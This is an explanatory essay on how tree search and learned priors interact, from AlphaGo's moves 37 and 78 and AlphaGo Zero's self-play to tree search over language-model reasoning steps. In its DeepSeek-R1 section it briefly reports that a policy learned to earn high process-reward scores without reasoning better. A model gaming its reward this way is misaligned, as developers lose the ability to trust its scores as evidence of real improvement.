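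KataGo's evaluations give no reason to think that AlphaGo needed move 37 to win, which is hard to reconcile with the usual account. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, calls the move decisive because about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. The stone may well have been in the right place, but a stone can turn out to be useful late in the game even if another move would have won just as easily.

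The developer also reports that a recent KataGo policy gives the move a probability of about 25% before any search, 2,500 times AlphaGo's figure. KataGo's policy learned from a huge amount of self-play, so it could pick up moves that human players avoided. The developer adds that move 37 involves no critical tactics. The possible continuations are fairly obvious, and the hard part is judging whether the resulting shapes will be good over the next 50 to 100 moves. Finding the move therefore doesn't require a deep search, although AlphaGo, with its human-trained prior, needed some search to raise it above the alternatives. KataGo's evaluations don't show which part of AlphaGo's evaluation raised it.

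### Move 78

AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of game 4. Lee then played a wedge in the centre of the board, placing a stone directly between two of AlphaGo's stones. Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) reports that commentators thought the move was brilliant and AlphaGo's reply, move 79, was a mistake. AlphaGo resigned after move 180.

The popular explanation is that AlphaGo failed to foresee the wedge because its policy gave the move a probability of 1 in 10,000. This is plausible as far as it goes. AlphaGo keeps searching while its opponent thinks, and it retains what it found about the move the opponent then plays. Suppose it searched for a minute before Lee played, running about 3.6 million simulations, and the wedge kept scoring 0.1 below White's main alternative. The wedge would have received about 90 visits with a flattened prior of 1 in 1,000, but only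 about 8 with a prior of 1 in 10,000. The published program adds the position after a move to its tree only once the move has more than 40 visits, so with 8 visits AlphaGo would have had no tree of replies to the wedge.

Soon after the game, one participant in the forum discussion *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, to which Solomon contributed, suggested that AlphaGo had read less deeply than usual when it answered the wedge because it had so little earlier analysis to build on. Another pointed to a chart of the players' times, which shows that AlphaGo spent its usual minute or so on move 79, whereas a human would normally have taken longer over such a surprise. So AlphaGo lost the benefit of earlier analysis, but it still had about a minute to search with the wedge already on the board.

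AlphaGo replied at K10. Solomon, a strong amateur, argued that L10 was better and would have left Lee worse off. The position was hard to read, and the professional An Younggil said he hadn't seen L10 while watching the game. AlphaGo spent an ordinary amount of time on its reply, which is a small clue about the search. If a better reply had been overtaking K10 in value but still trailing in visits, AlphaGo's rule for extending the search would probably have made it take longer, so the visits and the values may both have favored the wrong move.

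Messages that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, posted during the game point to a second failure, which the popular account leaves out. He wrote that AlphaGo had made its mistake at move 79 but realised it only around move 87. He then explained that he meant the output of the value network, which "was around 70% at move 79 and then dived on move 87" (NPR, 2016). AlphaGo had searched and played moves 81, 83 and 85 in between. The wedge was already on the board throughout, so the wedge's prior no longer mattered. If Hassabis was quoting the network's direct evaluation of each position, the priors of the later moves didn't affect those figures either.

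The 70% estimate may have been right when Lee played the wedge. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), KataGo keeps a comfortable lead in the continuation after move 78, so AlphaGo's position was still good and a correct reply existed. Losing the game doesn't refute the estimate either, since a player with a 70% chance of winning loses three times in ten. If K10 did lose the lead, the error was that the estimate stayed high after that move. A more accurate value network would have lowered K10's action value during the search for move 79, and the search would then have sent more simulations to other replies, including L10 if its prior was high enough.

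The low prior explains why AlphaGo was poorly prepared for the wedge, and the evaluator error helps explain why it responded badly and then took so long to detect that its position had worsened. Both may have been necessary for the loss. Maddison said at the time that it was hard to tell exactly which of AlphaGo's weaknesses had caused the loss.

Three months later, in the talk mentioned above, Huang still presented the cause as an open question. His slide listed two possible causes, a horizon effect, with the answer too deep in the tree for the search to reach, and a weakness in the value network, which had seen too few similar positions in training. He said that the latest version had fixed the problem and now answered move 78 correctly. The forum member who summarized the talk thought that DeepMind had mostly just trained the program more. More training can improve both the priors and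 the value estimates, so this kind of fix can't identify the cause.

Huang's remark about the training set fits the way DeepMind trained the published value network. Each training position came right after one move picked at random from the whole board, so moves as strange as the wedge did occur. But after that, the self-play policy chose every move for both sides. The network could learn what usually happened when that policy followed up a strange move, which may be quite different from what happened when Lee did.

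The weakness may not have been limited to one rare move. Redmond thought AlphaGo's move 48 in game 5 looked like a mistake similar to the one in game 4, although AlphaGo still won game 5.

### What the search logs would show

Of the match's 1,033 moves, these two became famous because they surprised people, so we can't use them to estimate how often AlphaGo overruled its policy. Move 37 is enough to show that a search can play a move to which its human-trained policy gives a very low probability. Move 78 shows that AlphaGo's evaluations could stay wrong for several turns in a row. Saying more about either move would require the numbers from inside the search.

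Silver and colleagues published numbers of this kind for one position from an informal game against Fan Hui. For the possible moves, their figure shows the value network's evaluation, the action value from the value network alone, the action value from rollouts alone, the prior and the share of visits. It also shows the line of play that the search considered most. The figure leaves out priors below 0.1%, so it would not have shown move 37's prior. For the match against Lee, *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”* (Garlock, 2016) reports that DeepMind's commentaries include some of AlphaGo's real-time assessments, but an assessment of who is winning doesn't show how the search divided its visits or why.

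A log of the prior, the visit count and the two action values for move 37 and its main rival throughout the search would help show what guided AlphaGo's choice. If the value network's average for move 37 rose above the rival's and the visits followed, while the rollouts were neutral or favoured the rival, then the value network overrode the prior. If the rollouts favoured move 37 and the value network didn't, then the rollouts were responsible. DeepMind could also rerun the search many times from the same position, with and without each evaluator. This would be a proper replacement test and would also show how often AlphaGo chose the move.

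For move 78, we would first need the log's count of visits to the wedge before Lee played it. The numbers for K10 and L10 during the following minute matter more. If L10 had a low prior and hardly any visits, the policy kept the better reply out of the search. If L10 had thousands of visits and its action value still stayed below K10's, the search covered the better reply, but AlphaGo passed it over because of the evaluations.

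## How did self-play search find strategies outside human play, and did players adopt them?

AlphaGo's search could choose moves that its policy, trained on human games, rated as unlikely, but doing so didn't change the policy. If the position before move 37 had come up again, the move would have had the same low prior and the search would have had to find it again. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), trains its policy on the results of its own searches. It started from random play and used no human games.

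### The training loop

A single network reads the position and produces both the priors and the value estimate. There are no rollouts. The program plays against itself with 1,600 simulations per move, which takes about 0.4 seconds. For every position it stores each move's share of the visits and, once the game is over, the winner. Training then adjusts the network to make this quantity as small as possible:

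(z − v)² − Σ π(a) × ln p(a).

Here z is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not, v is the value estimate, π(a) is a move's share of the visits, and p(a) is the policy's probability for that move. (The full formula also includes a small penalty on large weights.) The first term is smallest when the value estimate matches the result of the game, and the second when the policy's probabilities match the visit shares. Training therefore makes the policy predict what the search will choose, and makes the value estimate predict who wins when both sides choose their moves by searching. The improved network then guides the next searches, which produce better targets.

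The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol already had part of this loop. DeepMind trained the value network on fast games that the whole program played against itself, rather than on games that the policy played without search, and repeated the procedure several times.

Self-play needs some variety, or it would only reinforce the moves the network already prefers. AlphaGo Zero adds random noise to the root priors and chooses each of the first 30 moves of a training game at random, in proportion to visits. A move with 5% of the visits is therefore played about one time in twenty, and the value estimate can be trained on the game's result. A new network starts generating the training games only if it wins more than 55% of 400 test games against the current best network.

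### How an improbable move becomes a habit

PUCT penalizes departures from the policy prior, which keeps the result of a single search close to the policy. Training then updates the policy to match that result, so in the next search PUCT penalizes only departures from the updated policy.

The table uses the formula for the ideal visit shares to show how the better move's prior grows with each round of search and training. The example has two moves, c = 1 and 1,600 simulations, and the policy initially gives the better move a probability of 0.1%. It assumes that the search knows both values and that the network learns the ideal shares exactly.

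| Rounds | Better by 0.1 | Better by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 75% | 0.17% |
| 2 | 95% | 0.28% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 1.3% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 13% |
| 15 | over 99.9% | 56% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 89% |

With the larger advantage, one round of training is nearly enough. With the smaller one, a search can raise the move's share of visits to only about 1.7 times its prior, but the next search uses that higher share as its prior. After 15 rounds of training, the policy gives the move a 56% probability before any search, whereas a single search with the original prior would need about 52,000 simulations to give it 56% of the visits.

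In this simple model, the prior ends up near 100% from any starting point above zero, and the starting point affects only how long that takes. Real training is slower and less regular because the network has to fit millions of positions at once, its value estimates are noisy, and a position may have hundreds of legal moves. The search also has to visit the move before its prior can rise.

### Strength with and without search

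DeepMind trained its strongest AlphaGo Zero for 40 days on 29 million games of self-play. With five seconds per move, it reached an Elo rating of 5,185. Its network playing alone, always choosing the move with the highest probability, reached 3,055. With a gap of 2,130 points, the network alone would almost never beat the full program. Although the policy had learned from the search throughout training, it was still far from able to replace the search.

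Even without search, AlphaGo Zero's network was rated only 89 points below the full AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, which searched with 176 graphics processors. AlphaGo's policy network was rated 1517 without search, on a scale with roughly the same anchors. Self-play doesn't account for the whole difference, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. When Silver and colleagues compared designs on identical training data, the newer type of network added over 600 points to the searching program's rating, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more.

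A fairer test of self-play compared two networks of the same design, one trained by self-play and the other on human games. The human-trained network learned faster at first, but the self-play network overtook it within 24 hours. The program using the self-play network was stronger even though that network was worse at predicting professionals' moves. On a set of professional games, the self-play network's first choice after three days of training matched the professional's move 49.0% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the human-trained network.

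### What AlphaGo Zero found in Go

Players study joseki, standard sequences of moves in a corner, and AlphaGo Zero's training games contain many of them. Silver and colleagues recorded when each one first appeared and which was most frequent at each stage of training. After 10 hours, the most frequent was a weak sequence. After 47 hours, it was the 3-3 invasion, in which a player places a stone diagonally underneath an opponent's stone on the 4-4 point and takes the corner territory. In return, the opponent gets a wall of stones facing the centre. Professionals had long known this invasion, but they usually saved it for later in the game because they thought the wall was worth too much in the opening. AlphaGo Zero later switched from the usual continuation to a variation that was new to human players.

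AlphaGo Zero also learned things in a different order from humans. Beginners learn early about ladders, in which one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in its training.

Yet much of what self-play found was already familiar to human players. The training games came to include the standard ideas about openings, influence, territory and the life and death of groups. The 40-day network's first choice matched the professional's move 51.3% of the time, slightly more often than the three-day network's. Some of those moves were no doubt forced, but the agreement is still considerable for a network trained without human games.

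### What AlphaZero found in chess

AlphaZero, the successor program, learned chess in much the same way. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for human concepts inside its network. They trained simple linear models, called probes, to predict concepts such as king safety from the network's internal activity. For many concepts, the probes did better with this activity than with the raw board description, so the network was computing something relevant to those concepts. Many concepts emerged at about the same time early in training, while the program's choice of moves was changing rapidly. They developed in a very similar way in a second training run.

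The probes also help explain how the value estimate changed during training. Early on it depended mainly on material, the total worth of each side's pieces, and king safety and mobility became important only later.

McGrath and colleagues also compared AlphaZero's opening moves during training, which used no human games, with the history of human openings, and found that the program did not retrace that history. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) reports that AlphaZero still settled on many of the first moves that humans prefer, such as advancing the king's or queen's pawn two squares, in roughly the same proportions.

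A probe shows that a network contains information, but not that the network uses it to choose moves. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) supports this caution with results from another chess model, which plays at grandmaster level. Probes identified human concepts with up to 85% accuracy in the model's early layers but only 50–65% in the deeper layers, which do more to produce its strong play.

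### Did search escape the human prior?

AlphaGo Master is a better test than AlphaGo Zero of whether self-play search can move beyond a human prior, because Zero never had one. Master used the same network design and training algorithm as Zero, but its training began with human games, and it kept AlphaGo's rollouts and hand-designed inputs. In January 2017 it won all 60 of its online games against top professionals, so starting from human games did not limit it to human strength. It later lost to AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11. The human games may have left a lasting handicap, but the other differences between the programs could also explain the result.

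Self-play found these strategies through both search and the results of games. The loop in the table above would raise a move's prior just as quickly if the value estimate rated the move 0.01 too high. The result of the game, which the program works out exactly from the rules, corrects this mistake. If the move is bad, the program loses more of the games in which it plays the move, the value estimate falls, and later searches give the move fewer visits. This correction only works for positions that come up in self-play, and Go programs kept some blind spots. If a learned judge replaced the rules, the same loop would shift the policy towards whatever that judge rates highly, whether or not it is good.

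A program trained without human data can still learn human concepts, because training only on wins and losses can reinforce any concept that helps it win. Self-play programs have rediscovered human joseki and chess openings, which suggests that human players had already found much of what works in these games.

### Professional Go after AlphaGo

*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves, all from the first 60 moves of professional games played between 1950 and 2021. For each one, KataGo picked the move it judged best and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the player's. If KataGo's move led to a 60% chance and the player's to 57%, the player's move scored 97 out of 100.

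The scores had changed little over the 66 years before AlphaGo's victory, and rose clearly after 2016 and 2017. To measure novelty, the study found the first move in each game that produced a sequence of moves absent from all earlier games in the database. These novel moves began to come earlier, which reversed a long trend. (As a database fills up with games, one would expect novel moves to come later.)

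Before the change, novel moves scored 0.61 points lower than other moves on average. Afterwards, the other moves improved by 0.60 points and the novel ones by 1.11, which reduced the gap to about 0.09 points. The smaller gap explains little of the overall improvement, because each game has only one novel move under this definition. Among 60 moves, its extra gain of 0.51 points adds less than 0.01 to the average. Novelty could still have helped indirectly, by leading to positions that players then handled better.

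Players seem to have learned something they could apply in new positions, though memorizing the programs' moves may account for part of the change. When Shin and colleagues removed the moves that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total, the rest still showed the improvement. It also appeared in moves 21 to 50, although by move 21 99% of games have diverged from every previous game, and in replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred play. Adding 600,000 moves from games between AI players to the earlier records hardly affected the rise in novelty.

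KataGo itself learned through self-play, so a higher score partly means closer agreement with programs of this kind. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) checked a similar measure against the results of human games. The average gap between the player's move and the AI's was 3.43 for winners and 3.88 for losers. Winners should have the smaller gap if the measure reflects quality of play, but the difference is small compared with the variation between individual moves.

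Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, describe better evidence than timing alone that the programs caused the improvement. South Korean professionals serving in the army had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The same review summarizes *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2023), in which Choi, Kang and colleagues found that move quality began to rise when a free program of this type came out in early 2017. The gain levelled off at about two percentage points in less than two years, and younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

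The effect on openings looks smaller when viewed over a longer period. Beheim studied 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024 and classified them mainly by their first two moves. The mix of openings changed sharply in 2018, but the yearly rate of change then returned to its pre-AlphaGo level. The major families of openings stayed the same, and the change was smaller than in the 1930s, when young professionals in Japan tried many new openings.

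This doesn't contradict the rise in novelty, since a player can begin with two familiar moves and do something new on the seventh. An early 3-3 invasion would not show up in the first two moves. Beheim did find the same spike and decline in moves 3 to 5, and comparisons of the first 50 moves showed no new clusters of games. But his measure compares each year with the one before. A low figure in recent years means openings are no longer changing quickly, which would also happen if players had adopted the new moves and kept them.

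Another measure of adoption is how often programs and humans choose the same move. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann et al., 2022) cites a replay of 300 years of human games with a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. The program's agreement with the human players rises over the centuries, before they had any program to copy, and then climbs steeply from 2017. Players were apparently already moving towards this style of play on their own, and the programs sped them up.

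### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Go players mostly learned by studying the programs' moves. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract specific ideas from AlphaZero and teach them to four chess grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles.

They represented a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. To find one, they compared the line of play that the search preferred with worse lines from the same tree. They then looked for the simplest direction along which the preferred line scored at least as high at every step, or at least as low if the plan was to avoid something. Most directions found this way are useless or already known, so the study filtered them in several ways:

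- **Late learning.** The positions came from AlphaZero's games, and only from those where two strong versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move.
- **Teachability.** An earlier version of AlphaZero, which chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of a concept's example positions, trained on some of those examples. The researchers then tested it on the rest and compared this with training on random positions. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
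- **Novelty.** The researchers tried to reconstruct each concept from patterns of network activity in AlphaZero's games, and again from patterns in human grandmasters' games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's games gave the better reconstruction however many patterns they used. This removed another 27.1% of what was left.

The novelty test shows that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than it fits a sample of human games, but it doesn't prove that no human knows the concept. In one example, though, the idea clearly goes against normal principles. The grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move near the black king, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. A few moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen for a bishop and a knight. White is better after this sacrifice, but would be lost if the black pawn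 were still on its original square.

Each grandmaster first solved a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters went from 25% correct to 47%. Scores rose for eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, and no comparison group studied unrelated puzzles. The grandmasters may therefore have partly learned to expect strange moves, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge, although players at this level already look for them. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier, since random assignment doesn't guarantee equal difficulty in such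 small sets.

In tournament chess, any adoption has been gradual. Beheim cites research that found no clear jump in human skill after AlphaZero, although one followed Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov. Chess players had trained with superhuman programs for about two decades when AlphaZero appeared, whereas Go players got their first ones in 2017.

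## What changes when a language model proposes the steps?

A Go program gets its list of legal moves from the rules, and the policy only has to rank them. A language model has to write its own options because there are far too many possible next sentences to list, so the search considers only the few that the model produces. This changes how the policy and the evaluator share control, even if the program still selects with PUCT.

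### One search from start to finish

In Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with +, −, × and ÷ to make 24, using each number once. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, used this puzzle to test an early tree search over a language model's reasoning. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, their system works as follows:

1. The search starts from a text that contains just the four numbers.
2. A prompt asks GPT-4 for possible next steps, each a single operation. One of them is 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10.
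3. A second prompt asks GPT-4 whether the remaining numbers can still make 24. It answers "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", three times per candidate, and the system turns the answers into a score.
4. The system keeps the five best candidates, drops the rest and goes back to step 2. From 4, 4 and 10, the step 10 − 4 = 6 leaves 4 and 6, and 4 × 6 = 24.

This is a beam search with the same model as proposer and evaluator. On 100 fairly hard puzzles, it solved 74%. GPT-4 solved 4% when it wrote its reasoning in one go, and about 60% of those attempts had already failed at the first step. Even if a perfect judge had picked the best of 100 such attempts, the success rate would have been only 49%. (These figures are now mainly of historical interest. A later method, *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026), solved 81% with fewer tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes.)

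A beam search never returns to a candidate it has dropped. For small crosswords, Yao and colleagues used a depth-first search, which follows the most promising word first and backtracks when GPT-4 judges that some remaining clue is impossible to fill. It solved 4 of 20 puzzles. Sometimes GPT-4 rejected a correct grid because it didn't recognise a rare word, such as "agend", which it took for a misspelling of "agenda". Without this pruning, the search reached the correct solution in 4 puzzles, including 3 that the pruned search had missed. In those 3, the proposer could write the solution, but the evaluator's pruning had kept the search from reaching it. The unpruned search still submitted only one of its 4 correct solutions, because its rule for choosing a final grid was poor, and it got fewer words right overall.

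### AlphaZero's search with sentences as moves

In *AlphaZero-like Tree-Search Can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training*, Feng, Wan and colleagues (2023) replaced the prompted judge with a trained value network. In their system, TS-LLM, a move is usually one line of reasoning. When a simulation reaches a leaf of the tree, the language model samples several next lines and the system removes exact duplicates. The rest of the simulation works as in AlphaZero, with the language model's probabilities as the priors in PUCT. After five simulations, the system commits to the most-visited line and searches again from there.

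The proposer was a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, fine-tuned on each task. The last column of the table shows a simpler method that uses a similar number of tokens or more. It samples several complete answers and takes a vote, weighted by an outcome reward model.

| Task | One answer | Tree search | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 41.4% | 51.9% | 52.3% |
| Game of 24 | 12.7% | 63.3% | 50.6% |
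| PrOntoQA (logic problems) | 48.8% | 99.4% | 83.2% |

Search had a clear advantage on two tasks and none on GSM8K. It also needed a competent evaluator. When Feng and colleagues prompted the untrained 7-billion-parameter model to act as the evaluator, as Yao and colleagues had done with GPT-4, accuracy on Game of 24 fell to 8.1%, lower than without search.

They also ran something close to a replacement test. After one round of training the policy and the evaluator on the search's own results, they tried all four combinations of old and new on GSM8K. The old pair scored 51.9%. A new evaluator alone raised this to 53.2%, a new policy alone to 54.1%, and both together to 56.5%. The policy made slightly more difference, but the standard deviations over three runs were 0.3 to 0.9 points, so the order could easily be due to chance. The order was the same on a second task, in which a much smaller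 model chose single tokens to raise its score from a reward model. Like AlphaGo's Elo ratings, these scores measure how well the system did, not which answers it chose.

### Steps that never enter the tree

In AlphaGo, a move with a prior of 0.0001 is in the list from the start, and a long enough search will visit it. In TS-LLM, a line that the model didn't sample when the program expanded a state is missing from that tree, and further simulations only explore the lines already there. The chance that a line gets in depends on the model's probability for it and the number of samples:

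| Probability of the line | 6 samples | 20 samples | 50 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47% | 88% | 99.5% |
| 0.01 | 6% | 18% | 39% |
| 0.001 | 0.6% | 2% | 5% |

This limit had a large effect on Game of 24. TS-LLM solved 44.2% of the puzzles with at most 6 candidates per state, 63.3% with 20, and 74.6% with 50, while the token count slightly more than doubled.

A small sample can be enough if the policy is good. In *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces*, Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2021) trained versions of MuZero that considered only a random sample of moves at each position, drawn mostly according to the policy. In Go, which has 362 possible actions, including the pass, the version with 50 samples played nearly as well as the one that considered every action. They note that a program could also draw more samples at states it visits often, to include steps the first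 draw missed.

Another way around the problem is to treat each token as a move. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary in one pass, so the program can list every possible move. But this makes the tree very deep, since a paragraph of reasoning may take hundreds of moves. *DeepSearch* (2025), which applies tree search during training, instead uses chunks of 256 tokens, with up to about 64 chunks per solution. Longer chunks made the tree narrower and the search less likely to find a correct path.

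### A prior that can act twice

In TS-LLM, the language model's probabilities determine which lines enter the tree and then serve as priors in PUCT, so an unlikely line is penalized twice.

Suppose two possible lines have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the program draws six samples and merges the duplicates. The second line gets into the tree 47% of the time, with a prior of 0.1, so its average prior over many searches is only 0.047. For a line with a probability of 0.01, the average is about 0.0006, a seventeenth of the probability the policy assigned. When the probability p is small, the average is roughly the number of samples times p².

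Hubert and colleagues derived a corrected prior for PUCT. If the program samples from the policy itself, each action's prior should be its share of the samples. An action that appears once in six samples gets a prior of 1/6, and its average prior over many searches equals the policy's probability. In their experiments, this was much more robust than using the policy's probabilities again. When every sample is different, the corrected priors are all equal, so the policy affects which candidates the search has but not the order in which it tries them. The same is true of searches that use the older UCT rule, which has no prior. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives UCT as the standard rule for this kind of search.

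When the selection rule includes the prior, the prior has a strong influence on language-model search because the simulation budgets are small. The weight λ on staying close to the prior is 0.61 in TS-LLM with c of about 3, six candidates whose priors add up to 1, and five simulations. It is 0.005 in AlphaGo with c = 5, 250 moves and a million simulations. TS-LLM's values run from −1 to 1, so even a fairly large difference in value may not overcome the prior before the search ends.

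A sentence's probability is a poor guide to how promising its idea is. It is the product of the sentence's token probabilities, so ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35 and thirty give 0.04. Unless the program corrects for length, the prior favours short steps. The probability also depends on the wording. If the model could phrase an idea in ten ways, each with a probability of 2%, the idea has a total probability of 20%, but each phrasing ranks below a rival idea with a single phrasing at 10%.

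### Many branches, few ideas

A language model may propose several steps that express the same thought in different words, whereas different moves in Go lead to different positions. In *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search*, Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by running a beam search on GSM8K with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They used a second model to turn each continuation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Most pairs of continuations from the same state had a similarity above 0.95, where 1 is the maximum.

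Two solutions to the same maths problem are bound to look similar by this measure, even if an arithmetic mistake makes one of them wrong. The number of different final answers is more informative, and it tended to be lower where the continuations were more alike (the average rank correlation was about −0.5).

Huang and colleagues then reduced the number of samples and candidates wherever the proposed steps resembled each other. In one test, a Monte Carlo tree search with the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B used 14,000 tokens per problem instead of about 134,000, and its accuracy on a standard set of maths problems rose from 88% to 89%. On the much harder AIME competition problems, accuracy rose in some setups and fell in others. So at least on the easier problems, most of the original search explored branches that added almost nothing, and the number of simulations or samples greatly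 overstates how many alternatives such a search has considered.

### No exact result along the way

Neither kind of search can score a half-finished line exactly, but a finished game of Go has a known result. A language model working on a new problem usually has no answer key, and TS-LLM has to use a learned reward model even for complete solutions. The main exceptions are problems where a proof checker or software tests can check the answer. Wei and colleagues report in their 2026 survey that search helps most where such checks exist, with typical gains of 10–40% over a single answer in mathematics and programming, and that it adds little in open-ended writing.

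The type of evaluator also affects how the search should pass scores back up the tree. Suppose a step has ten continuations and only one passes an exact test. The average score is 0.1, but the step is worth 1 because no opponent can stop the system from taking the successful path. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend backing up the maximum when the check is pass or fail, and the average when scores are noisy, since the maximum of several noisy scores is often high only by chance. Averaging gives a good step a low score when many bad continuations follow it, so the action values also reflect the policy's weaknesses.

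### More simulations, lower accuracy

With so few distinct options and only estimated scores, a larger search doesn't always give better answers. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) followed the TS-LLM setup with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and increased the number of candidates, the search depth and the number of simulations. They compared the standard AlphaZero-style search with their own version, ReSCALE.

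| Budget | GSM8K, standard | GSM8K, ReSCALE | Game24, standard | Game24, ReSCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 56.0% | 55.1% | 74.4% | 71.6% |
| Medium | 56.7% | 57.9% | 84.3% | 83.4% |
| Large | 53.6% | 58.4% | 82.9% | 85.3% |

On GSM8K, the large standard search used 16,000 to 18,000 tokens per problem and did no better than best-of-32, which scored 53.4% with 3,500 tokens. The evidence for a decline on Game24 is weaker, because the drop is only 1.4 points and the standard deviation between settings is about 1 point.

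Ugadiarov and colleagues examined the trees behind wrong answers and found that the standard search had put most of its visits into a few steps and neglected others that might have been better. Larger budgets made the imbalance worse, and because the program favours the most-visited step, it kept choosing the same ones.

ReSCALE takes its selection method from Gumbel AlphaZero. At the root, it scores each candidate by adding random Gumbel noise to the logarithm of its prior, and keeps the top few. It then uses sequential halving, which divides the simulation budget into rounds, gives each remaining candidate the same number of simulations within a round, and drops the worse half after each round. With 8 candidates and 24 simulations, each candidate gets one simulation in the first round, the best four get two each in the second, and the last two get four each in the third.

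In a separate test with 50 simulations, ReSCALE scored 60.1% on GSM8K. Replacing sequential halving with PUCT lowered the score by 4.7 points, and removing the noise lowered it by 1.7. Sequential halving was therefore the main fix. It tests every shortlisted step equally before the search concentrates on any of them.

The new rule also gives the evaluator's values more weight relative to the prior. When it ranks the survivors, it multiplies each value by at least 50 before adding the logarithm of the prior. If a step is ten times less probable than its rival, a value lead of less than 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, can offset the difference. The language model and the value network stayed the same, so by the replacement test the selection rule steers the result. Errors in the value network may still have contributed to the decline, because a rule that tests every candidate several times depends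 less on one misleading early score.

### DeepSeek-R1's failed attempts and later results

The AI company DeepSeek tried tree search and process reward models while developing its reasoning model R1, but dropped both. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains why. The tree search divided answers into smaller parts, and the company trained the policy and the value model on the results, much as AlphaZero does. But text offers exponentially more continuations than chess. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how the project developed, adds that DeepSeek limited how far each node could expand, which could leave the model stuck in a local optimum, where every nearby alternative looks worse. The search also depended on the quality of the value model, which guided every step and was hard to train. Without a better value model, repeated search and training didn't keep improving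 the system as they had in Go.

Process reward models had related problems. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a single step and to judge whether it is correct. In large-scale training, the policy also learned to get high scores from the reward model without reasoning better, and retraining the reward model took more resources. DeepSeek instead trained R1 with fixed rules that checked the final answer and the format. R1 is therefore an example of a strong reasoning model trained without an explicit search tree.

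Later work has found ways around some of these obstacles. Hou, Hu and colleagues (2025) confirm in *TreeRL* that ordinary Monte Carlo tree search is inefficient here, since it solved fewer problems than independent sampling with the same amount of compute. Their method first writes complete answers, then starts new branches at the tokens where the model was least certain. It needs no separate value model, because during training the program can check finished answers against the answer key and value each step by the share of answers below it that are correct.

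The method generates 30 answers that share some of their text, using about as much computing as generating 16 independent answers. Hou and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with each approach, then tested it without search. It averaged 44.5% on six mathematics and programming benchmarks after training with trees, compared with 41.6% after training with independent answers. Two other models gained 2.1 and 1.3 points, though not on every benchmark, and tree training used more computing for the model updates. These results come from models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, so they don't show how much explicit search would add to the largest systems of 2026.

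## Does a language-model proposer confine the search to what it would have said anyway?

A line of reasoning that the model never samples can't enter the tree, and the evaluator only chooses among those the model writes. It therefore seems that a search can't produce anything new, since its result is always something the model might have written without a search. In their 2025 survey, Wei and colleagues express the premise as a formula in which the search returns the highest-scoring line of reasoning among those it explores, and the model and the budget limit what it can explore.

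When the model writes every candidate, the search can only choose among the model's proposals. Whether this confines it to answers the model "might have written" anyway depends on whether that phrase means answers with a probability above zero or answers that would turn up in a practical number of samples. A tree search can return answers that have a nonzero probability but would take billions of times more samples than is practical to find by sampling alone.

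### Impossible answers and improbable ones

A language model normally gives every token in its vocabulary a probability above zero. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that every finite text therefore has some probability, though many correct answers are so improbable that nobody will ever see them. If confinement means giving a text zero probability, the proposer excludes nothing. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) concedes that even random tokens would produce a correct solution, given an astronomical number of tries.

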